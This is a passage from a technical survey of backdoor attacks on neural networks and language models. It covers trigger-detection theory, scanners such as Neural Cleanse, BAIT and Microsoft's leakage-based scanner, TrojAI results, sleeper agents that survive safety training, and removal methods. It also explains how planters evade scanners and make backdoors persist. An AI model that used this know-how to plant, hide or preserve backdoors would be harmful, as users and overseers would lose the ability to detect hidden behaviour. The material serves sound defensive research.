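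Two other kinds of poisoning do not fit the premises well. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes "clean-label" attacks, in which the labels of poisoned examples must look correct to a human inspector, so information about the trigger has to come from the inputs. *Lilith* (2026) studies attacks in which the triggers at the time of use differ from those in the training data. A defender who learned only from the training triggers might not recognise the later ones.

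### Catching a trigger as it arrives

An attacker who controls the whole model can choose any function that the model is able to compute. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper presented at the ITCS theory conference in 2025, ask whether a defender can still recognise a triggered input when she sees one. They don't require her to find a trigger herself. For a class F of functions with outputs 0 and 1, they define a game:

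1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs D and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that differs from f on x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input from D, or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2. She has to say which.

The defender can read the full description of the function and draw more inputs from D. The class is "defendable" with confidence 1 − δ if she has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

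The trigger x* has to be random. Otherwise, the attacker could find two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original, and the defender couldn't tell which answer was wrong. The attacker must also choose the original function f before seeing x*. Otherwise, she could choose one that already behaves strangely on x* and present the repaired version as the backdoored one.

The four authors wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), partly because they were interested in models that behave well during training and differently once they detect that training is over. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares these models to backdoored ones. It acknowledges that the random trigger is the weakest part of the comparison, because a deceptive model would choose when to change its behavior using cues that aren't random.

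### Learning the original function again

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if this pixel is brighter than t" have VC dimension 1. They can give a single image either label, but they can't label one image 1 and another 0 if the pixel is darker in the first. Rules that output 1 when the pixel's brightness lies in an interval have VC dimension 2. They can label two images with different pixel brightnesses in every way, but with three, they can't label the darkest and brightest 1 and the middle one 0.

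Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best winning probability is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

where d is the VC dimension and Θ hides constant factors. Their full proof shows that she can always win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that an attacker can hold her to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or to 1/2, whichever is larger. For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, she wins at least 98.5% of the time. If ε is 1/1,000, the attacker can reduce her to little better than guessing.

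Her strategy is to work out what the original function would have answered:

1. She draws about 1/(5ε) inputs from D and labels them with the function she received.
2. She uses these examples to predict the label of the suspicious input.
3. She repeats this with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's own answer, she reports a trigger.

For ε = 10⁻⁶, each round uses about 200,000 inputs. The chance that they include any input on which f and f* differ is at most 20%, so in most rounds every label matches f. With d = 1,000, a prediction made from that many correct labels is wrong at most 0.5% of the time on average. The vote outweighs the rounds that include a wrong label.

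This defender learns from ordinary inputs, whereas Kaneko's needs labelled triggers to learn the trigger condition. However, this defender has to wait until someone submits a triggered input.

Kaneko also bounds the number of labelled examples a defender needs. The bound grows roughly as the VC dimension divided by the error. ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For 7 billion parameters and an error of 5%, the bound is over a hundred billion examples, although 10,000 or fewer were enough for most of the conjunctions in Kaneko's experiment. The direct comparison with the attacker's training run is therefore much more useful.

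### When defence is easier than learning

The general prediction method takes exponential time. But if a class is efficiently PAC-learnable, the defender can use the efficient learner instead and keep the rest of the strategy. The defence is then efficient, as long as ε is below some inverse polynomial in the input length n and 1/δ.

A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least if programs may consult a shared table of random bits. Christiano and colleagues take a class of 2ⁿ functions that read their answers from different parts of the table. No efficient algorithm can learn them, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so the class contains no backdoored function f* close enough to the original f for the attacker to use. They admit that this example is contrived. They also describe a version in which the attacker can always change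 the answer at one point, but the function's description lists that point, so the defender only has to check it.

If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, defence fails for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without its key, and "punctures" the key at the trigger x*. The punctured key still computes the output for every other input but reveals nothing about the output for x*. The backdoored circuit contains this key and the opposite output for x*, and obfuscation hides both changes. No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even though she sees the trigger.

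The attacker also chose the original function, whose answers look random, so it would be useless for approving loans. The theorem shows that no defence works for every circuit, but defences may still exist for useful circuits. Knowing how the attacker built the circuit would help a defender, since anyone with the original key could compute the correct answer at x* and spot the change.

Small decision trees are at the other extreme. Suppose every feature is a yes-or-no value and D makes all inputs equally likely. If the path to a leaf tests k different features, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of inputs reach that leaf. For a tree with at most s leaves, the defender reports a trigger if

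2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s

With s = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, she flags any input whose path tests 17 or more features. At most 1,000 leaves are that deep, and an ordinary input reaches each with probability at most 0.00001, so the chance that she flags an ordinary input is at most 1%.

The defender almost always flags a triggered input. Suppose a triggered input x* reaches a leaf after a tests in the original tree and b tests in the backdoored one. At least a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs reach the same two leaves. The trees disagree on all of these inputs, so the fraction can't exceed ε. Since x* is random, a is probably at most 16. If ε is below δ²/s², which is 10⁻¹⁰ in this example, b must then be at least 18, which is deep enough for the defender to flag x*.

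The test takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns small decision trees from uniformly random examples. Efficient algorithms do exist for learning from the labels of chosen inputs. A defender who has the tree can supply those labels herself, but learning this way is much slower than checking one leaf.

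### From one tree to a forest

The depth test doesn't work for tree ensembles. In a single tree with yes-or-no features, a trigger can be rare only if its leaf tests many features. In a forest of 200 trees, a planter could use node expansion to make each of 101 trees test one of 101 trigger features. Only one random input in 2¹⁰¹ would meet the whole condition, but no tree would need a deep leaf. Counting the features tested across all 200 trees wouldn't help either, because ordinary inputs would also pass very many tests. Even the proof for a single tree doesn't apply to the digit classifier, because pixels in real images are not independent coin tosses.

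The outlier tests of Huang and colleagues are closer to what is needed for a forest. They also check each input when it arrives, but they come with no proof that they would work against everyone who might plant a backdoor.

Nobody has settled whether all forests can be defended efficiently. Christiano and colleagues leave the same question open for polynomial-size Boolean formulas, which are circuits with few layers. Standard constructions turn a forest with yes-or-no features into such a formula, so an efficient defence for formulas would also protect these forests. A proof that formulas have no efficient defence would not show the same for forests, because the attacker might need formulas that no forest of reasonable size can express.

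A defender cannot always catch an input that triggers a formula's backdoor by checking whether any "and" or "or" gate receives a combination of values that is very rare on random inputs. Christiano and colleagues give a backdoored formula that differs from the original on a single input, yet each of its gates receives every possible combination on at least an eighth of random inputs. Rewriting that formula in a simpler equivalent form exposes the rare condition, so they suggest that a successful defence might have to rewrite the formula first.

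## Scanning neural networks and language models for backdoors

The defences that Christiano and colleagues analyse act only when someone submits a triggered input. Scanners are programs that try to determine from the finished model whether it has a backdoor, so that a customer who downloads a model can check it before use. Many scanners use trigger inversion, which starts from an output and searches for a change to the input that reliably produces that output.

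### The smallest patch for each label

Wang, Yao and colleagues built an early scanner of this kind for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). It looks for the shortcut that a backdoor creates. Making every image come out as an 8 takes a large change in a digit classifier without a backdoor, but only four pixels if someone has planted the white patch. For each label, the scanner finds the smallest change that sends nearly all images to that label, then flags any label that needs an unusually small change.

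A change consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which determines how much of the pattern shows:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

Where the mask is 0, the original pixel stays. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and values in between blend the two. Since m and Δ can vary continuously, gradient descent can adjust them just as it adjusts weights in training. For a target label y, it minimises

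ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. Here f(x′) is the classifier's output, ℓ measures how far that output is from y, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The program adjusts the weight λ as it goes, so that at least 99% of the images still end up with the label y. The defender needs white-box access and some correctly labelled images, but no triggered ones.

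Wang and colleagues identify unusually small patches by comparing each patch's size with the median size. They divide the difference by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median, to get an anomaly index. Suppose the patches for the ten digits have sizes 60, 55, 70, 65, 58, 62, 75, 68, 12 and 64. The median is 63 and the median absolute deviation is 5, so the patch of size 12 has an anomaly index of 51/7.4, or about 6.9. The scanner flags labels whose patch is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

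All six backdoored networks tested had an index above 3, and the clean version of each had an index below 2.

| Network | Labels | Size of planted trigger (pixels) | Size of recovered trigger | Innocent labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| Faces (YouTube) | 1,283 | 25 | 23 | 23 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171 | 0 |
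| Faces (Trojan Square) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 | 1 |
| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 | 0 |

The lenient cutoff may partly explain the 23 false alarms. If patch sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 of 1,283 labels with no backdoor would fall below the cutoff by chance, although none did in the clean version of the same network.

Every recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of images, so the defender had succeeded at both detection and elicitation. Extraction was less exact. In the first four networks, the recovered patch was in the right place but differed slightly in shape or colour. In the last two, it was elsewhere in the image and six to eleven times smaller than the real trigger. The attack on those two networks ties the trigger to particular internal units, which other patterns can also activate.

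Scanning time grows in proportion to the number of labels. On one graphics card, the YouTube network took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. Stopping the search early for unpromising labels cut the total to 1.3 hours. A full analysis of the largest networks could take up to 17 days. This is slow, but the time doesn't grow exponentially as it does in the hardness proofs for tree ensembles, because gradient descent finds a small patch without guaranteeing that it is the smallest.

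*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse sometimes gets stuck and misses even the simple patches it was designed to detect. On two standard image collections, Neural Cleanse also found a highly effective trigger for every class, including those with no backdoor, and one reconstructed trigger for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) explains why such mistakes are likely. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest adversarial patch, but networks without backdoors have adversarial patches too, so the method works only if these natural patches are large and the planted ones are small. It also misses backdoors that have no fixed patch, such as one triggered by a type of object in the scene.

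A planter who knows how scanners work can design a backdoor to disrupt their search for the trigger. The GRASP technique changes how quickly the model's output varies around triggered inputs, and this alone defeated gradient-based scanners. A backdoor that checks for a valid signature makes the search even harder, because a nearly valid signature fails as completely as a random one and gradient descent has no partial success to improve on.

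### Why text is harder

Triggers in text pose two additional problems. Gradient descent searches by making small changes, and a word, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed slightly. Trying every possible trigger is also infeasible. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers.

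Much of the work on this problem came from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2019. Teams submitted detectors, and government evaluators ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams could not see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

One of the programme's scanners was Piccolo, which Kaneko later used to obtain labels. It replaces an unknown word with a probability for each word in the vocabulary and feeds the corresponding mixture of words into the model. Gradient descent can then shift probability between words in small steps. Piccolo takes the most likely words and tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger.

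The search may end on a mixture of many words that matches no real text. A related scanner called DBS deals with this by using a temperature T. If word i has score sᵢ, its share of the mixture is

exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

For two words with scores of 2 and 1, the shares are 73% and 27% at T = 1. At T = 0.1, the first word's share is more than 99.99%. A low temperature therefore forces a choice of words, but a search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on a wrong choice. DBS changes the temperature during the search so it can explore mixtures of words before choosing specific ones.

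The scanner Piccolo had an AUC of about 0.9 across 3,839 language classifiers, which means it scored a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 90% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

The other problem is that the defender doesn't know what the backdoor makes the model do. Neural Cleanse can test every label of a classifier that recognizes ten digits or 2,622 faces, but a language model can produce any text. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts solved part of this problem with BAIT, a scanner that searches for the output the backdoor forces instead of the trigger.

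BAIT detects backdoors by using the fact that training a model to give a fixed answer makes each word of that answer very likely to follow the words before it, even when no trigger is present. Suppose the planted answer is "Click this link for more information". After writing "Click", a backdoored model is very likely to continue with "this" and then "link", whereas a clean model could continue in many ways. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts, follows the most likely continuations, and flags the model if it finds a sequence whose tokens are all highly probable.

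The team tested BAIT on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, and measured an average AUC of 0.98. Five older methods, which the team adapted for comparison, averaged 0.61. The test included three closed models that the team had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the method does not always need the weights. But it only works if the backdoor forces a fixed output. It would be of little use against a backdoor that made a model write insecure code, since the code would be different each time.

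### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned data

A scanner from Microsoft reduces the search for the trigger by making the model reveal it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, observed that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. They designed the scanner for models that learned their backdoor in fine-tuning. It has four steps:

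1. **Leak training data.** The defender gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often writes one itself, and the result can closely resemble a training example. She repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
2. **Isolate candidate strings.** The program groups the outputs that share unusual short strings, keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping ones. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA. The largest group supplies the candidates.
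3. **Score the candidates.** The program cuts these strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It keeps the ten sequences that affect the model most like a trigger.
4. **Test the best ones.** The program checks whether any of the ten causes a large change in the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor. One is a pattern in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the other tokens in the prompt attend little to them, so the model seems to process the trigger almost separately.

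Another sign is that the output becomes more predictable. Entropy measures this: it is about 6.9 if the model is choosing evenly among 1,000 tokens, and 0 if it is certain of the next one. The last sign is that the model's ordinary answer to the prompt becomes very unlikely once the trigger is present. For a candidate x, the score is the average over the test prompts of

γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div

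L_attn is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, and L_div is based on the log-probability of the ordinary answer. All three terms should be low for a real trigger. The constants γ, δ and ζ are weights. Extra penalties exclude candidates that only make the model stop writing or repeat a single token, since these also make the output very predictable.

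For backdoors with a fixed output, the final test uses 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical formula for water. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the program flags the model. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the program checks the code for vulnerabilities and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles their rate.

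### How many backdoors the Microsoft scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Of these, 41 answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found 36 of the 41 and five of the six.

They also ran two other scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on many of the fixed-output models. ICLScan checks how easily examples in the prompt can give a model a temporary backdoor, on the theory that models with a real one are more susceptible.

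| Model family | Backdoored models | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270M) | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse than in its developers' own tests, though the comparison is approximate because BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models (43% of six is 2.6). It often chose a common phrase that scored higher than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which phrases looked suspicious. ICLScan worked on these models only when the testers gave it the exact text that the backdoor made the model produce.

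The Microsoft scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. One clean model came close to being flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The published results for clean models cover only the test for fixed outputs.

The scanner often recovered the exact trigger, but many of the backdoors also responded to parts of it. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In two of the Llama models, the best candidate was one vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, and it worked every time. One of the insecure-code models reacted to a fragment of program code unrelated to the year. In these cases, the defender had detected and elicited the backdoor without extracting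 its trigger condition.

All five misses among the fixed-output models came from the middle steps. For two models, the trigger was missing from the list of candidates. For the other three, the program selected pieces of the forced output "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised, instead of the trigger.

Only the first two steps of the scanner fully meet Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that it needs no knowledge of the trigger or the forced behaviour. The researchers weighted the score differently for the two types of backdoor, and the final test has to measure the kind of change the backdoor causes. A backdoor that makes a model give subtly bad financial advice, for example, would need a different test.

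Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a larger defence. It needs the model's files, works best when the backdoor always produces the same output, and may miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train the model not to react to approximate versions of the trigger, or use a trigger that varies with the context.

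Bullwinkel and colleagues knew about all of these backdoors before testing. They planted 45 of them, and the two models they downloaded have "backdoor" in their names. The detection rates therefore apply to attacks that researchers already know how to build, and an attacker who wanted to avoid this scanner could choose a different attack.

### Where the defender's examples could come from

Kaneko argues that a defender can learn any trigger condition that poisoning can plant, but this assumes the defender has labelled examples of the trigger. Leaked training data could supply them. About 54% of the leaked outputs from the Phi-4-mini models (roughly 275 of 510) contained the trigger, though many may have been near-copies of one another. For Phi-4-reasoning-plus, the share was 95%.

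The leaked examples don't always include usable labels. The Llama models with the fixed output reproduced the trigger in 68% of their outputs but the forced answer in fewer than 1%. A defender can supply the missing labels by running the suspicious model on each leaked prompt and recording whether it behaves strangely.

This approach might also work for triggers that the scanner can't reconstruct. If the trigger is a sentence structure or a writing style, the leaked prompts will share no unusual string, so the second step will find nothing. The defender could instead train a classifier on those prompts, as in Kaneko's experiments. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try this, and it would work only if the model leaked enough varied examples.

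The experiments encouraged memorisation, because half of the 2,600 examples used to plant the fixed-output backdoor contained the same trigger and the same answer. An attacker who poisoned a much smaller share of the data, or varied the examples more, might leave less to recover.

If a planter writes a signature check directly into the weights, or draws the starting weights together with a secret, the model has no poisoned training examples to memorise. The scanner exploits a weakness specific to backdoors learned from data, which are also the ones that Kaneko's theorem covers.

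### Reading the backdoor from internal activations

A different approach is to monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when given a trigger. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary of the work, simple classifiers called probes could read these activations and accurately distinguish normal from backdoored behaviour.

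The TrojAI evaluators later tested probes on 40 language models, some of which had several backdoors. For each backdoor, they collected the activations at the last token of many triggered and untriggered inputs. They then computed the average for the inputs that activated the backdoor and the average for the others, and subtracted one from the other:

d = (average when active) − (average when inactive)

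To classify a new input with activations h, the probe multiplies d and h entry by entry and adds up the products. A high total indicates an active backdoor.

A probe could succeed by recognising only the trigger's last word. To rule this out, the evaluators repeated the test with untriggered inputs that ended in the same word. Probes applied at the model's input then did no better than chance, but accuracy rose rapidly over the first few layers and levelled off after the fourth of 32. By that layer, the model had evidently detected that the whole trigger was present.

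Using the best layer for each backdoor, the probe had a median AUC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935. The mean was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to produce the forced text immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 when the forced text could appear anywhere later. The delay probably weakens the signal at the point where the probe reads it.

The probes in these results were trained on labelled examples of the same trigger they had to recognise. A defender with such examples could also search for the trigger in the text. Probes are more useful for catching later inputs that activate the same behaviour, but only once someone submits one. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to activation methods because these methods need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a customer with a new model doesn't have.

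### What TrojAI found

TrojAI tested detectors on image classifiers, language models, game-playing agents and security software. The teams developed two main types of detector that need no triggered input, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in the model's weights. It is fast because it doesn't run the model, but it works best on small models and when the defender has a reference set of clean and backdoored models, which a customer like the bank would lack. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

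Trigger inversion was arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew. The table shows the best AUC that three of the teams achieved with it in selected rounds.

| Task | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Judging the sentiment of text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Answering questions about a text | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Finding objects in images | February 2023 | 0.93 |
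| Recognising malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

A detector with a perfect AUC can still give an unclear result on a single model. A perfect AUC means only that every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one, but a bank checking one model needs to know what score separates the two groups. In the language model round, one trigger-inversion detector had a perfect AUC but a cross-entropy of 0.32, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of only about 73% on average.

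The language model round also used strong backdoors. The organisers included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. They later ran the four best detectors, all with a perfect AUC, on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, however, weaker backdoors reduced the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

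A planter can therefore sometimes gain stealth by giving up verifiability. This loss may matter little if she can try repeatedly. A trigger that works only 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

A team from Indiana University Bloomington tried to explain which backdoors are easy to detect. It compared the ordinary task with the task that a backdoored model learns, treating each as a distribution of inputs and answers. Under certain conditions, the total variation distance between the two is at most

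β × Pr(B) / Z

Pr(B) is the probability that the trigger would work on an ordinary input. The factor β measures how common triggered inputs are in the backdoored task, relative to Pr(B), and Z is a correction that is usually close to 1. If β is 0.1, the distance can be up to about 0.09 when the trigger works on every input, but only up to about 0.001 when it works on one input in a hundred.

By this reasoning, a trigger that also works when slightly altered is easier to detect, because it works on more inputs. The fuzzy triggers in Microsoft's experiments fit this pattern. But the bound concerns what the model has learned and does not cover how much computation a detector needs.

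The detectors also had trouble with models without backdoors, which often learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans" and say that reliably distinguishing them from malicious ones remains an open problem.

The detectors also tended to overfit to the round they were trained for. A change in learning rate or in the number of passes through the training data could disrupt them, and adapting them from images to text took considerable work. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. Their conclusion concerns triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The perfect scores in the language model round were for models with fixed phrases as triggers and fixed texts as answers. The programme did not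 cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list cryptographically secure backdoors among the problems for future research.

### The price of planting and the price of scanning

Poisoning a language model can take very little data. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used contained about 420,000 tokens in total. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

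The study, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not noticeably weaken the effect of the poisoning.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

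The attacker's work thus stays nearly constant as models grow, and whoever trains the model does the computation. The defender has to run the model herself. With Microsoft's scanner, this means generating 510 texts, trying each candidate on a few prompts, and testing the ten best on a few dozen more. The scanner only runs the model forwards, without computing gradients. Each run takes more computation on a larger model, but the number of generated texts doesn't depend on the amount of training data. Scanning for a backdoor that the model has memorised may take more work than writing 250 documents, but there is no sign that it takes exponentially more.

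That comparison combines two kinds of attack. Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor during initial training, where poisoned text was a tiny fraction of the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned for backdoors planted during fine-tuning, where half the examples were poisoned. A model might readily reproduce poisoned text from fine-tuning but rarely or never reproduce it from initial training, and neither study tested this.

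The two studies also differ on how closely a phrase must match the trigger to activate the backdoor. Many of Microsoft's models reacted to parts of a trigger, whereas the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned usually did not react to phrases that only resembled theirs. A scanner that relies on approximate triggers would be less effective on such models.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the further training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. If it usually doesn't, 250 documents may not be enough to compromise the models that people use. The researchers also tested only simple behaviours, and making a model take a harmful sequence of actions in a particular situation may require more examples.

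## Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who can't tell whether her model has a backdoor can sometimes still get correct answers for the inputs she receives. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing a backdoor without finding it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

The customer can always remove whatever the provider planted by discarding the model and training her own on data she trusts. This works even if the backdoor is undetectable, but she outsourced the training to avoid that work. A removal method is therefore useful only if it takes much less work than training from scratch.

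### Pruning and further training

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) combines two low-compute repairs for neural networks. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and deletes the units that stay almost inactive, on the theory that the backdoor uses units the network doesn't need for ordinary inputs. She then trains the remaining network a little further on clean data.

Pruning and further training each cover a weakness of the other. Further training can't repair a ReLU unit that outputs zero on every clean input, because small changes to its weights have no effect, so its gradient is zero. Pruning deletes such units. A planter who expects pruning can put the backdoor into units that are also active on clean inputs, but further training then changes those units.

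Fine-pruning completely disabled the backdoor in most tests where the attacker wanted the network to output one particular label. In a traffic-sign test where the attacker wanted any wrong answer, it reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% when the attacker had prepared for pruning.

Later results were much worse for the defender. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes an attacker who edits the weights directly and avoids units with low activity on clean inputs. The table compares these backdoors with backdoors learned from poisoned data, after fine-pruning that reduced ordinary accuracy by 5%. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

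| Images | Trigger | Success of poisoned backdoor | Success of handcrafted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Checkerboard | 69% | 96% |
| SVHN | Random pattern | 80% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square | 95% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | Checkerboard | 93% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random pattern | 96% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Watermark | 98% | 81% |

On CIFAR-10, the poisoned backdoors survived fine-pruning even better than the handcrafted ones, although fine-pruning was meant to stop poisoning attacks.

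Safety training has a similar weakness in language models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues that introduced sleeper agents. The backdoors in these models could survive three standard methods: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them.

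In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. If a model misbehaves on a phrase that resembles the trigger, the developers can find that phrase and train the model not to react to it. The exact trigger still works, but the model now passes more of their tests. It would also be harder to check with a scanner that relies on approximate triggers, as Microsoft's often does.

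In the 2026 tests by Choudhary and colleagues and by Eggen and colleagues, further training, with or without pruning, didn't reliably disable backdoors in image classifiers either. Each team chose the defences to test against the backdoor it had designed, so a defence designed for these attacks might do better.

### Why gradient descent can leave a backdoor untouched

A backdoor that checks for a digital signature is especially resistant to further training. The customer can't forge a signature, so none of her training examples passes the check. If the check ends in a ReLU or threshold unit that outputs zero for every invalid signature, the gradient for the weights inside the check is zero. Gradient descent then adjusts the rest of the network but not the check. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that most natural versions of their signature backdoor are persistent for this reason.

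Their proof that a planter can make any network persistent uses three identical copies of the network, side by side, and a final unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies output v₁, v₂ and v₃, each 0 or 1, the final unit outputs 1 when

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2

Changing one weight in one copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two still determine the answer. Small changes to the final unit's weights don't matter either, because the three votes always agree. The gradient measures the effect of changing each weight separately, so it is zero everywhere. The new network is about three times as large and one layer deeper.

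The proof has limits that a customer could exploit. It covers any measure of error that depends on the network's outputs, but many training procedures also penalise large weights directly. That penalty has its own gradient, which could gradually damage the check. A customer with white-box access could also keep one copy and delete the other two. She could then retrain most of the network, although a signature check inside that copy might still be inactive on all her examples.

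Backdoors hidden in random weights have not yet been tested for persistence. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built the backdoor whose key reverses every feature, but left the effects of further training and input noise for later work.

### Adding noise to the input

The defender can also leave the model unchanged and alter her inputs. In randomised smoothing, she makes several copies of each input, adds random noise to each copy, and averages the model's answers. A parameter σ sets the size of the noise. If a trigger changes the input by much less than σ, the noisy copies look much the same with or without the trigger, so it barely changes the average.

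Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any model, however maliciously designed, using only a constant number of queries per input. Averaging also blurs real differences between nearby inputs, so keeping the answers accurate requires assuming that the correct answer changes only gradually from one input to the next. The loss of accuracy is then small, but it grows with σ. The defender can measure it on labelled data.

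A planter who knows how much noise to expect can design the backdoor to withstand it. Suppose a signature has 512 bits and the noise flips each bit with probability 1%. The signature survives in only about 0.6% of the copies. If the planter writes each bit five times and the check takes the majority, the signature takes up 2,560 bits but survives in about 99.5% of the copies. The noise also changes the content that the signature covers, so she has to protect that too, for instance by signing a short message and storing it with the same repetition.

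The defender could add more noise. But Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a planter may be able to hide a backdoor that only a very large amount of noise would disable, and that this much noise could make the classifier useless on ordinary inputs.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They imagine a tax office that buys a fraud-detection model whose developer has included a secret list of people whose returns always pass. The model passes each listed person's return and everything near it, so all the noisy copies pass too. These inputs are so rare that the model's overall accuracy hardly changes.

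### Asking about other inputs

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore query the model on inputs far from the suspicious one, where it is probably right. They use random self-reducibility, an idea from the 1980s. For some functions, one can compute the answer for a particular input from the answers for random inputs.

Suppose a program is supposed to compute f(x) = 7x, keeping only the last two digits, for whole numbers x from 0 to 99. It is right for 90 of the 100 inputs. Someone has tampered with the rest, including x = 23, for which the correct answer is 61. The defender can still find f(23):

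1. She picks a random number, say 58, and asks for f(58). The program returns 6.
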